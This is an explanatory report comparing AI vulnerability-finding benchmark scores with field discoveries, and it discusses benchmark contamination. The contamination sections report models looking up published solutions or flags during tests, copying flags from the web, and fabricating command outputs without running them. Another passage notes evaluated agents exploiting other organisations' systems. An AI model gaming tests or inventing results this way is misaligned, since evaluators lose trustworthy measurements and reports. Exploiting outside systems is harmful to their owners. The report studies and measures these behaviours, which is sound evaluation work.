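# AI security benchmarks and real-world vulnerability discovery: how their progress compares

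## What is being compared: benchmark scores and vulnerabilities found in the field

A software vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to break a program's security, for example by crashing it from outside, reading data it should protect, or taking over the machine it runs on. Security researchers have looked for such flaws for decades, by reading code and with automatic testing tools. Since 2024, AI systems that run on large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) have also been used to look for them. Their progress is recorded in benchmark scores and in the vulnerabilities they have found in the field.

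This report compares two records of AI progress in security, benchmark scores and field results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and a system's score is the share of those tasks it solves. Field results are the vulnerabilities that AI systems find in software people actually use. Both records rose steeply between 2024 and late 2026. Whether field results lagged behind the scores, matched them or outpaced them depends a good deal on what each record counts, which is easiest to see in the history of a single bug.

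### One bug from code to patch

OpenSSL is an encryption library that much of the internet relies on. For probably about two decades, it contained a memory bug unknown to its maintainers. Unusual inputs could make the library read or write memory outside the area set aside for it, which is called an "out-of-bounds" access. Such errors can crash a program, and the worst let an attacker run their own code.

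Google (2024) found the bug with OSS-Fuzz, its service for continuously fuzzing open-source projects. Fuzzing means automatically running a program on many generated inputs and watching for failures. To fuzz a library, someone has to write a fuzz target, a small program that passes the inputs to chosen functions. In this case, a language model wrote the target, fixed its own compilation errors, ran the target, corrected obvious mistakes and sorted the crashes by cause. The model relied on a scaffold, surrounding software that supplied details of the project's code and returned the results of each attempt. Targets from this system found 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that already had hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing, and Google thought the existing human-written targets could not have reached the one in OpenSSL.

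A memory error may corrupt data without crashing the program. Fuzzers therefore usually run a test version that contains a sanitizer, a tool that adds checks around risky memory operations and stops the program with an error report when a check fails. The input that triggers the report is a proof of concept (PoC), which anyone with the same version of the program can run to confirm the flaw. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a widely used benchmark of the same name, describes how OSS-Fuzz generates a PoC for each vulnerability it finds, reports the flaw to the developers and then keeps checking whether their patch has removed it.

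Google reported the OpenSSL bug on 16 September 2024. It was a zero-day, a vulnerability the software's maintainers didn't know about when it was discovered. The maintainers then had to triage the report, which means deciding whether it was real, new and serious. A reported vulnerability that turns out not to be one is called a false positive. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-9143* (2024), OpenSSL reserved a CVE, the public identifier and record for a disclosed vulnerability, on 24 September. The record became public on 16 October, the day OpenSSL published the fix.

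OpenSSL (2024) rated the bug Low, the bottom of its severity scale. An out-of-bounds write might in principle let an attacker run code, but attackers had no obvious way to deliver the harmful input through the protocols the maintainers knew of. Google presented the same find as a milestone for automated bug-finding. Both descriptions are fair, but a tally of vulnerabilities omits them and counts the bug like any other.

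Crashes, reports, confirmed vulnerabilities and CVEs are different units, and announcements do not always make clear which they are counting. Google Project Zero (2024) described how Big Sleep, an AI agent (an LLM system that plans and carries out its own steps), found a memory bug in the database engine SQLite in early October 2024 and proved it with a crash. SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before the faulty code had reached an official release, so a count of flaws in released software would leave it out. A slower case was a flaw that OpenSSL (2026) disclosed on 27 January 2026, 138 days after researchers at the security company Aisle first reported it. Someone else had reported it independently in the meantime, and the separate reports resulted in a single CVE.

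### Finding, proving, exploiting, fixing

Work on the OpenSSL bug involved finding it, proving it and fixing it. A fourth activity, exploiting a bug, means building a working attack, which takes more than causing a crash. People often cite evidence about one of these activities as evidence about another, although the same model can get very different results on each, even with the same bugs.

In work with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Anthropic then asked the model to turn the bugs it had reported into exploits, over several hundred runs that cost about $4,000. The model succeeded with two, and those worked only in a test environment without the browser's sandbox, the barrier that contains the damage when one part of a browser fails. The number of vulnerabilities found was therefore a poor measure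 of how many ways into Firefox the model had. Anthropic did not expect the gap between finding and exploiting to last, and it has since narrowed. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in other organisations' systems. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) counts this incident among the best-confirmed evidence of what agents can do.

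Finding a vulnerability is easily confused with proving that it exists, and the difference matters when comparing benchmark scores with discoveries in the field. In CyberGym's main task, the agent receives the source code and a description of the flaw, including its type, rough location and cause, and has to produce a proof of concept (PoC). A high score is evidence that a system can prove a vulnerability somebody else has found, whereas a count of zero-days is evidence about finding. Some benchmarks cover more of the sequence. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) takes agents through discovery, PoC and patch, using 920 real vulnerabilities.

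A patch that stops the PoC may still leave the cause in place or break something else. Human patches fail too. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability. In their review, a preprint led from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and not yet peer reviewed, they rate AI systems separately on discovering, validating and patching vulnerabilities, and on checking patches. They also rate how much of each task a human still did, which a benchmark score does not show. Public credits often leave this out as well. OpenSSL's January 2026 advisory lists the Aisle researchers who reported each flaw and the person who wrote each fix (sometimes an OpenSSL developer, sometimes someone from Aisle), but it does not show what share of the work an AI system did.

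### A share and a count

Wang and colleagues published both kinds of number together. The best systems they tested solved about 20% of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, and the project also led to the discovery of 34 zero-days. The zero-day count can't be expressed as a percentage, because nobody knows how many undiscovered vulnerabilities there were to find.

Comparing the growth of benchmark scores with the growth of vulnerability counts can mislead. Suppose the best system solves 20 of a benchmark's 100 tasks one year and 80 the next, while the number of real vulnerabilities that AI systems find in a year rises from 10 to 300. The score has grown by a factor of 4 and the count by a factor of 30, but these factors aren't directly comparable, because a score that starts at 20% can grow at most fivefold, while a count has no such limit. The result also depends on the scale used. Measured as the odds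 of success (solved tasks divided by unsolved ones), the same benchmark gain is from 0.25 to 4, a factor of 16.

The finds are more slippery still, since their meaning depends on facts that the count leaves out:

| Quantity | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks solved, out of 100 | 20% | 80% |
| Share of real bugs found, if 1,000 exist | 1% | 30% |
| Share of real bugs found, if 100,000 exist | 0.01% | 0.3% |
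| Finds per project, if the search covers 10 projects and then 600 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The same headline could describe very different amounts of progress. If 1,000 bugs exist, the systems have gone from finding almost none to finding nearly a third of them, but if 100,000 exist, they have still found less than 1%. In the bottom row, the systems have not improved at all by the measure shown, and people found more bugs only because they ran the systems on sixty times as much software.

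### The missing total

*STADS*, a 2018 paper on software testing, proposes using a method from ecology to estimate the total number of discoveries a fuzzing campaign could make. It treats these discoveries like species. If *n* samples have revealed *S(n)* species, statistical estimators give a figure *Ŝ* for the full number, and *S(n)/Ŝ* is the estimated share already discovered. Ecologists have used such methods to estimate that Earth has 8.7 million species, of which they have discovered about 14%. The estimate can help a security researcher decide whether a fuzzing campaign is worth continuing.

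However, the estimate depends on the sampling method and does not easily account for the bugs described above. Google's team also found a new flaw in a cJSON function that a human-written fuzz target already covered. Project Zero tried to rediscover Big Sleep's SQLite bug by conventional fuzzing but did not find it in 150 CPU-hours. An estimate based on the older campaigns would have described only the bugs those campaigns could reach. AI systems are interesting largely because they search differently and so may find bugs that the earlier sampling could hardly have detected.

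Spring (2023) goes much further in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* and argues that the supply is in practice unlimited. The argument starts from Rice's theorem in the theory of computing, which states that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. It follows that no tool can list all the vulnerabilities in arbitrary software. Spring adds that a vulnerability is a breach of a security policy, and policies differ. An internet name server that answers queries from anybody can be working properly in one organisation and vulnerable in another, even though the code is identical. The theorem rules out a universal method of listing flaws, but it does not show that any particular program has endless flaws, and verification tools can establish specific properties of specific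 programs. The point about policy seems harder to answer, because if what counts as a vulnerability changes with the setting, the total is not a fixed number even in principle.

Historical evidence is mixed on whether vulnerabilities in mature software become depleted. Lbath and colleagues cite work that found no clear depletion, and other work that found a decline in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits. They treat the question as open and grade systems by precision, the share of reported vulnerabilities that turn out to be real, because one can check every report but cannot know what a system missed. Without knowing the missed flaws, nobody can calculate recall, the share of all existing flaws that a system finds, outside a benchmark.

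Even within a benchmark, not knowing the total number of vulnerabilities causes problems when agents can search freely. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can report a real flaw that the test's creators missed, which is then scored as a false positive. It recommends that experts regularly review unmatched findings and add real flaws to the answer list. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes benchmarks that reward only one chosen vulnerability per task, because an agent that finds a different real defect gets no credit.

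### Three ways to compare

Benchmark scores and vulnerabilities found in the field have no common unit, but they can still be compared by date (which rose first), by ranking (whether the models that score higher also find more real bugs) and by rate (which grows faster). "Lagged", "matched" and "outran" mean something different in each comparison.

| Comparison | Field results lagged | Field results matched | Field results outran |
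|---|---|---|---|
| By date | Scores rose clearly first and real finds followed later | Both rose with the same generation of models | Real finds rose while scores were still low |
| By ranking | Higher-scoring models find no more real bugs than lower-scoring ones | The order by score and the order by finds agree | Models with about the same score differ widely in real finds |
| By rate | Finds for a given effort grow more slowly than the score | Both grow at a similar pace | Finds for a given effort grow faster than the score |

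Dates are the easiest data to collect, but benchmark scores and field results are published on different schedules. A developer can publish a benchmark score on the day it releases a model. A field result usually comes out later, because finders commonly give maintainers 90 days to release a fix before making the details public. A lag of three or four months may therefore reflect disclosure practice rather than a difference in ability. A first find also doesn't show that the number of finds is rising. Big Sleep found a bug in SQLite in October 2024, eight months before the CyberGym paper reported best scores of about 20%. This order suggests that field results were ahead, but it rests on one bug, and the Big Sleep team thought that a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably be at least as effective.

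Comparing how benchmark scores and bug counts rank models doesn't require tracking progress over time, provided that every model gets the same targets, scaffold and budget. Shi and colleagues ran five models for 12 hours on each of 11 real programs. They scored how much additional code the models' test inputs exercised, and separately counted the bugs they could confirm. The models found 7, 4, 5, 2 and 0 bugs, listed from the highest score to the lowest. Only the second and third are out of order, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is about as close to "matched" as five models can come without identical rankings. The evidence is limited, however, because the score and the bugs came from the same runs, the counts are small, and the bugs could include ordinary malfunctions as well as security flaws.

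People most want to compare rates of progress, but this is the hardest comparison to make fairly. Counts of vulnerabilities found in the field need to be adjusted for effort, such as projects searched or money spent, and public announcements often omit this information. Benchmark scores also have a ceiling. Anthropic noticed in late 2025 that its model Opus 4.5 was close to solving all of CyberGym, and any growth in real finds after that point will outpace the score because it has little room left to rise. Field counts could understate improvement, since a better model may find fewer bugs than its predecessors if it searches code they have already searched.

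## Security benchmarks and how fast scores rose

Interpreting a benchmark score requires knowing what the agent started with, what it had to produce and how the designers checked the result. The simplest designs are capture-the-flag (CTF) sets, security puzzles in which an agent proves success by retrieving a hidden string, the "flag". Cybench has 40 such puzzles and NYU CTF Bench has 200. CyberGym and its successor CyberGym-E2E, both led from the University of California, Berkeley, use real vulnerabilities that developers have since patched. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) and *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) test whether agents can go beyond causing a crash and build a working exploit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs simulated networks for agents to break into.

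| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What it must produce | How success is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, NYU CTF Bench | A puzzle, usually with a small amount of code | The flag | Comparison with the correct string |
| CyberGym, main task | Vulnerable source code, the compiled program and a short description of the flaw | An input that triggers the flaw | Runs on the vulnerable and the patched version |
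| CyberGym-E2E | Vulnerable source code and build tools, with no description | A triggering input and a patch | Crash before the patch, no crash after it, and the project's own tests still pass |
| ExploitGym | Source code, a description and an input that already triggers the flaw | An exploit that runs unauthorised code | A secret flag, then an AI judge that reviews the run |
| ExploitBench | Source code, a description and the developers' patch | As many as possible of 16 steps towards full control | An automatic test for each step |
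| AISI's network simulations | Access to a simulated network | A complete attack in many steps | Completion of the steps |

CTF puzzles are easy to grade, but their idealised settings leave out much of what makes real software difficult, so CyberGym moved away from them. Its median project version has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines of code.

### One CyberGym task from start to finish

CyberGym's 1,507 tasks come from 188 open-source projects. OSS-Fuzz found these vulnerabilities, mostly memory errors, and they became public between January 2017 and April 2025. To turn an old bug into a task, Wang and colleagues had to find the code change that fixed it. OSS-Fuzz updates projects daily, so the fix had to be among the changes made in the day before the bug disappeared. They searched those changes by repeatedly testing the middle version and discarding the half that couldn't contain the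 fix. This gave them one version of the program from just before the fix and one from just after. They then had GPT-4.1 rewrite the developer's note on the fix as a description of the flaw. The median description is 24 words long.

In one example from the paper, an image-processing program reads past the end of a memory area when it loads a certain type of file. The agent, GPT-4.1 running in the general-purpose coding scaffold OpenHands, receives the vulnerable source code, a copy of the program compiled with a sanitizer, and a description of the bug. The description names the faulty function and explains that triggering the bug requires one section of the file to be too short.

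The agent first searches the source code for the function's name. It reads how the program interprets the relevant section and finds a sample file in the right format among the project's tests. The environment lacks a tool for viewing the file's raw bytes, so the agent installs one. It then writes its own file, which must be valid enough for the program to start reading it but also contain the malformed section. The first attempt has no effect. The agent makes a small change to the file, and the sanitizer then stops the program and reports an out-of-bounds read.

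The agent passes only if its file crashes the vulnerable version and does not crash the patched version. If both crash, the file is triggering something the patch didn't fix, and the attempt fails even if it has exposed another real bug. The agent can't compare the two itself because it never sees the patched version. The check also assumes that the developers fixed the flaw properly. Wang and colleagues found 18 cases where the fix was incomplete and substituted later versions with complete fixes.

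Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report, according to a 2018 study that Wang and colleagues cite. So the task takes skill, but the description saves the agent a lot of searching. CyberGym has four difficulty levels, and most published scores are for level 1, the version in the example. Level 0 omits the description. Level 2 adds a trace showing where the program crashed, and level 3 also adds the patch. GPT-4.1 solved about 9% of the tasks at level 1 and 3.5% at level 0.

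### CyberGym scores from 2025 to 2026

Wang and colleagues ran the first CyberGym tests themselves. Most later scores come from developers testing their own systems. Some entries are "bare" models (a single model with an ordinary scaffold), while others combine several models with specialised software. AI Era's *CyberGym Benchmark* lists Anthropic's results for two bare models. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* introduced MDASH, which divides work among more than 100 specialised agents running on several models. TrendAI (2026), a security company, announced the highest score so far.

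| Date | System | Score | Type | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% | Bare model | Wang and colleagues |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% | Bare model | Anthropic |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.6% | Bare model | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% | Bare model | Anthropic |
| 12 May 2026 | MDASH | 88.45% | Multi-model system | Microsoft |
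| June 2026 | MDASH | 96.55%, counting any crash | Multi-model system | Microsoft |
| 26 August 2026 | AESIR | 97% | Multi-model system | TrendAI |

The best bare-model score rose from 17.9% to 83.1% in about ten months. On the odds scale introduced earlier, that is about a 23-fold increase. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a firm that compares published CyberGym results, Mythos Preview had one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks, so repeated attempts don't explain its score.

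Test settings may explain part of the rise. Wang and colleagues turned off extended reasoning in their main comparison to save money and allowed each model at most 100 steps per task. On a random subset of 300 tasks, GPT-5 rose from 7.7% with minimal reasoning to 22.0% with high reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 4 improved only slightly with the same change. The June 2025 figures therefore understate what some models could already do, although even 22% is far below 83%.

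The 50% score for Opus 4.5 comes from *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem*, by depthfirst, a security company that had just built its own system around existing models. Earlier models had peaked at about 28%, and depthfirst's system reached about 53%. Opus 4.5 then came within a few points of that without the extra engineering. The 50% score is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's remark that Opus 4.5 was close to solving all of CyberGym in late 2025. Allowing several attempts per task could account for some of the difference, but the published score means that about half the benchmark was still unsolved.

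Models on their own have barely improved on CyberGym since April 2026. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* gives 81.8% for GPT-5.5, 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol stood at 84.5% in August. Nearly all the later gains in the top scores came from systems built around models, and those systems' scores need more careful interpretation.

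Microsoft's two scores for MDASH are not directly comparable. The May score is for the standard level 1 task. The June score uses a looser measure that counts any crash, including crashes from flaws other than the one in the task, according to Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark*. Georgia Tech's *Taesoo Kim in Tech Times* dates the June score to Microsoft's Build conference on 2 June. CyberGym's leaderboard had MDASH at 91.0% in August, about 84 tasks below the June figure. If the June and August figures describe similar versions of the system, its score on the standard measure rose by less than three points after May, and most of the apparent eight-point gain came from the change in counting.

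TrendAI measured its 97% with the two-version check, according to its *Ranked First on CyberGym*, but its method was very different from Anthropic's single run. Its system, AESIR, uses seven models from four providers. It stores inputs that worked on earlier tasks and reuses them on related ones, and TrendAI developed it over 60 rounds. About 30% of its successful PoCs came from fuzzing and similar methods, without calling a language model. The main model is Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than Mythos Preview. The 14-point difference between 83.1% and 97% is therefore a poor guide to how much AI models improved between April and August.

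Several other systems had passed 90% by then. Just before TrendAI's announcement, the security company Sangfor led with 93.2%, and Fudan University reported 91.2% for its agent Whitzard. NSFOCUS, another security company, claims 95.02% with a system built on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu.

### The last few points on CyberGym

Some of CyberGym's remaining tasks are hard for reasons that have little to do with security skill. In the May run, MDASH sometimes searched the wrong part of the code, and 82% of those cases had a vague description that named no function or file. In other cases, the agent prepared its input for a different fuzzing tool than the task used, so an otherwise sound PoC failed.

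After the June run, Microsoft examined the 52 tasks that MDASH still missed. In 34, MDASH failed to build a working PoC, often because the program accepted only complex file formats. In 10, it found the flaw but wrongly dismissed it as a false positive, and in 8 it didn't identify the intended flaw. Some of its PoCs crashed the program locally but not in the official test environment. Newer models could solve up to 23 of the 52 under the looser any-crash rule, so at least some of these tasks were difficult rather than broken.

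depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* argues that the benchmark reached saturation, the point where scores no longer distinguish strong systems, before anyone reached 100%. In the company's own tests, some apparent failures came from mismatches between the description, the patch and the expected answer. It thinks that the difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than better security work. TrendAI's result suggests that a system can get past 95%, but a result that took 60 rounds of development on a fixed public set of tasks fits depthfirst's argument quite well.

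### Finding a flaw without a description

CyberGym-E2E gives the agent no description of the vulnerability and also requires it to write a patch. For each of the 920 tasks, Shi and colleagues gave the agent an old version of a project with at least one known vulnerability, a $10 budget for model use, and a 90-minute time limit.

Under a spending limit, GPT-5.4 found, proved and patched a flaw in 65.9% of the tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 43.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 37.9%. Opus 4.6, which costs more per unit of text, reached 62.6% without the spending limit. The previous generation of models from the same three companies had scored between 19% and 23% on an initial set of 615 tasks, under the same limits as the newer models. The best score almost tripled in one generation, although the set of tasks also changed.

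The models lost most of their points on finding a flaw and proving it, rather than on writing the patch. When Shi and colleagues gave the newer models a PoC and a crash report and asked only for a patch, all three scored between 83% and 87%. Some of the patches that passed were shallow, adding a check where the program crashed without fixing the underlying defect.

On CyberGym-E2E, an agent can get credit for any flaw that causes a suitable crash, even if it isn't the vulnerability the designers had in mind. Shi and colleagues therefore also checked whether the agent's patch stopped the original PoC. GPT-5.4's patches did so in only 22.2% of the tasks. The best result was 26.2%, for Opus 4.6 without the spending limit.

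The 65.9% figure is closer to what matters when searching current software, since the searcher will usually accept any real vulnerability. The 22.2% figure is more relevant to a maintainer who wants to know whether a search would catch one particular dangerous bug. Even the higher figure may overstate how often an agent would succeed on current software, because every version in the benchmark contained a vulnerability to find.

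### From a crash to an exploit

Each ExploitGym task gives the agent an input that triggers a vulnerability, which is what the agent has to produce in CyberGym. The agent must then develop that input into an attack that runs unauthorised code. Of the 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary applications, 185 involve V8 (the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser), and 193 involve the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Each test environment contains a new secret flag that the agent can reach only by breaking the program's security. An AI judge then reviews the run to check that the agent used the intended vulnerability rather than an easier route.

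In the main tests, with standard defences switched off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17.5%), GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13.4%), GPT-5.4 solved 54 and Opus 4.6 solved 15. Turning the defences on reduced the success rates substantially, though not to zero. Academic researchers designed the benchmark, but Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models took the top places, helped run some of the experiments.

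The size of the gap between two models depends heavily on the benchmark:

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.6% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% | 13.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% | 17.5% |

From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the CyberGym score rose by a quarter, while the number of ExploitGym tasks solved rose more than tenfold. Comparing field results with benchmark progress could therefore lead to opposite conclusions, depending on the benchmark chosen. Performance also varies by type of software, which total scores don't show. GPT-5.5 solved fewer tasks than Mythos Preview overall but more Linux kernel tasks (22 versus 12).

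A pass-or-fail exploit test doesn't show how far a failed attempt got. Lee and Brumley divided exploitation into 16 steps and applied them to 41 vulnerabilities in V8, all reported in 2024 or later. The early steps are reaching the faulty code and triggering the bug. The agent then has to gain control over memory inside V8's sandbox, extend that control beyond the sandbox and run its own code. V8's normal defences stay on. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of these bugs against the version of V8 in use, which gives some idea of the difficulty.

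Lee and Brumley test exploits directly instead of relying on a model's account of its own work. For example, to test whether an exploit can read arbitrary memory, the grading program hides a random number in memory and checks whether the exploit returns it. The number changes each time, so a stored answer won't pass.

In May 2026, the eight publicly available models in the study reached the vulnerable code on nearly every bug and often caused crashes, but almost none got much further. Among them, only GPT-5.5 ran its own code, on one bug, and it needed OpenAI's agent software to do so. Mythos Preview, then available only as a restricted research preview, ran its own code on 18 of the 41 bugs. A benchmark that scored progress only up to a crash would have missed most of this difference.

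Less than four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI also used a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, because the original no longer separated models. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release. The two scores alone don't show whether the newer bugs are harder or the older ones were easier because information about them had reached the model.

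The same commentary reports a score of 42.4% for Astra on ExploitGym. That is about three times the 13.4% that Wang and colleagues measured for GPT-5.5, but the test conditions probably differed. Machine Heart's report of OpenAI's earlier results lists GPT-5.5 at 25.95%, almost twice its score in the paper, and GPT-5.5-Cyber at 39.5%. Astra scored about three points higher than that specialised model.

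### Simulated networks and the length of tasks

Breaking into a company's network usually takes a series of steps on different machines, and a failure at any step can end the attack. AISI tests whether models can carry out such attacks in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One range, The Last Ones, models a 32-step intrusion into a corporate network. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 completed all the steps in 2 of 10 attempts and was the second model to do so, after Mythos Preview. At the time, no model had completed Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. The ranges lacked some of the defences of a real network, so completing one doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

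On AISI's separate set of expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% on average and Mythos Preview 68.6%, the reverse of their order on ExploitGym. GPT-5.4 passed 52.4% and Opus 4.7 passed 48.6%. Opus 4.7's result is surprising because it solved only 7 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. It spent an average of only 14 minutes per task on ExploitGym, so stopping early may explain some of its poor score there. The ranking of models depends on the test, so asking whether high-scoring models find more real bugs requires specifying which score is meant.

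AISI also measures progress by how long the cyber tasks that models can complete would take a human expert. Unlike a percentage score, this measure has no fixed ceiling, so it is easier to compare with a growing count of real vulnerabilities. AISI first estimated that task length doubled every 8 months, which is an increase of about 2.8 times a year. It later revised the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), AISI reported that newer models had exceeded both trends.

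To measure models by task length, evaluators need tasks long enough that the best models still fail some of them, and a reasonable estimate of how long each task would take a person. If a model completes almost all the tasks, its length limit is somewhere beyond the longest ones, but evaluators can't tell where.

### Which benchmarks still separate strong models

Cybench no longer separates the strongest models. LLM Stats' *CyBench* lists Mythos Preview at 100%, though the benchmark can still distinguish weaker models such as Grok-4.1 Thinking, which scored 39.0%. Purpose-built systems are also close to the limit of CyberGym's level 1, and the leading bare models score within a few points of one another. The original ExploitBench was difficult when it was published, but a perfect score was reported within months.

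The rebuilt ExploitBench, ExploitGym and the stricter measure in CyberGym-E2E all leave more room for scores to rise. A newer test from Vals AI, an evaluation company, may do so too. It uses vulnerabilities from after the period CyberGym covers and grades both PoCs and patches.

A test may not separate two models even when both have room to improve. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of OpenAI's model, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52% and 51% on evasion, the skill of avoiding detection. The gap was wider on single tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation, where Astra scored 100% and Sol scored 85%. Astra also solved one longer scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before, but it did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

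## Contamination from published vulnerability records and patches

Every vulnerability in CyberGym had a public record before it became a benchmark task, including the unpatched code, the patch, the developer's message explaining it, and an OSS-Fuzz input that triggers the flaw. Wang and colleagues took 1,368 of the 1,507 tasks from ARVO, a collection of such bugs packaged so that others can reproduce them. A bug with a CVE often has an advisory or a researcher's write-up as well. CTF benchmarks are also at risk of contamination because players commonly publish their solutions after a competition ends.

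If the published record or patch for a vulnerability in the benchmark reaches the agent, the benchmark is contaminated, and a correct answer no longer shows that the agent worked it out. This can happen through the model's training data, web searches during the test, or the files supplied with the task.

How much a leaked answer helps depends on the benchmark. In capture-the-flag benchmarks, the answer is a short string that a model can memorise and repeat. A CyberGym answer is an input file, and about two thirds of the reference files are longer than 100 bytes, so exact recall seems less likely. Remembering the patch is more plausible. The median patch changes seven lines in one file, typically adding a missing check on a size or value, so it shows where the flaw is. GPT-4.1 reproduced far more bugs when Wang and colleagues gave it a crash trace and the patch, which suggests that remembering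 them would help considerably.

### Answers in the training data

Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where benchmark questions and answers also circulate. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaked tests in four openly released base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers let each model keep writing after it had answered a test question, and sometimes the model wrote out the next questions from the same test with their reference answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval, a general programming test, this way.

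A commonly cited leakage rate for security benchmarks is about 14%, for InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 puzzles. The puzzles come from picoCTF, a high-school-level practice site, according to *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024). The 14% figure comes from the 2025 study of EnIGMA, an agent for CTF puzzles. Peng, Li and colleagues cite that study in *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), and Shi and colleagues take the figure from them in *SWE-Test*.

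The EnIGMA study found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a whole session, including the supposed output of its commands, without running anything. Peng and colleagues report that this "soliloquizing" affected 38.4% of the model's runs on InterCode-CTF and that the solution leakage rate was 14.1%. The leakage rate mainly describes one model from 2024 on an old and easy set of puzzles, so it is poor evidence about how current models do on CyberGym.

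*Reveree* (2026) tested for memorisation by giving models only a puzzle's description, with no files or tools, and asking for the flag. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the exact flag for 7.4% of the picoCTF puzzles. GPT-5 gave no exact flags, but 25.9% of its answers shared at least four consecutive characters with the real flag, which a model could sometimes achieve by guessing a likely word. On NYU CTF Bench, no model gave an exact flag. Memorisation evidently varies a lot between benchmarks, even ones of the same type.

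Wang and colleagues checked CyberGym for contamination by comparing scores on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after each model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends.

| Model | Disclosed before the cutoff | Disclosed after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) |
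| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) |

Three of the four models scored slightly higher on the newer bugs. The fourth, GPT-4.1, scored 42% lower, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination had a limited effect. They may be right, but the groups of newer bugs are too small to rule out a large effect. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 95% confidence interval calculated from these counts runs from about 8 points better on newer bugs to about 6.5 points worse, so half of its score could have come from memorization without this test detecting it.

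CyberGym's newest vulnerabilities date from April 2025, so the test also can't be used on models with later training cutoffs, because there are no post-cutoff tasks to compare. The analysis covers models that solved at most about 12% of the tasks, and it doesn't show whether memorization contributed to the rise to 83.1% by April 2026.

### Answers on the web

In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) added a web search tool to an existing CTF agent and ran it on 180 tasks from NYU CTF Bench. The success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. Some of that gain is legitimate, since human players also search for techniques and similar cases. But the logs contained 71 attempts to get the solution itself. In 63, the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in 8 it used a published write-up.

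In CTFusion, Lee and colleagues counted 71 retrievals during the test and explicitly distinguished these from memorisation in training. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, July 2026) instead describes them as "memorization events" and reports a 29% drop in success after removal.

The 29% comes from a separate experiment in which Lee and colleagues told the ordinary version of the agent not to use pre-trained knowledge of the task. The agent then solved 35 of 360 tasks (9.7%) instead of 49 (13.6%), a relative fall of 29% but only 3.9 percentage points. The difference of 14 tasks could be due to chance, and telling the agent to rely only on its own reasoning may also have discouraged it from using ordinary security knowledge.

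Newer models often look up answers when nothing prevents it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company dreadnode (2026) ran 22 models on 23 Cybench puzzles, with web access and no rule against finding the solution, and audited every transcript. In 78 of the 210 successful runs (37.1%), the model searched for a published solution or looked for the flag in the test environment. Earlier audits of Cybench found such behaviour in about 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. The rates aren't directly comparable, because the new audit counted more kinds of shortcut and the earlier tests may have included instructions against cheating.

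### Answers in the test files

A software repository normally contains the full history of its changes. If a benchmark's designers copy the repository without cutting off that history at the date of the bug, the agent can look up the future fix. One benchmark outside security gives an idea of the effect. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) removed this information from SWE-Bench-Pro, a test of general software engineering. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 57.45% to 50.58%, and GPT-5.4's from 59.90% to 56.58%.

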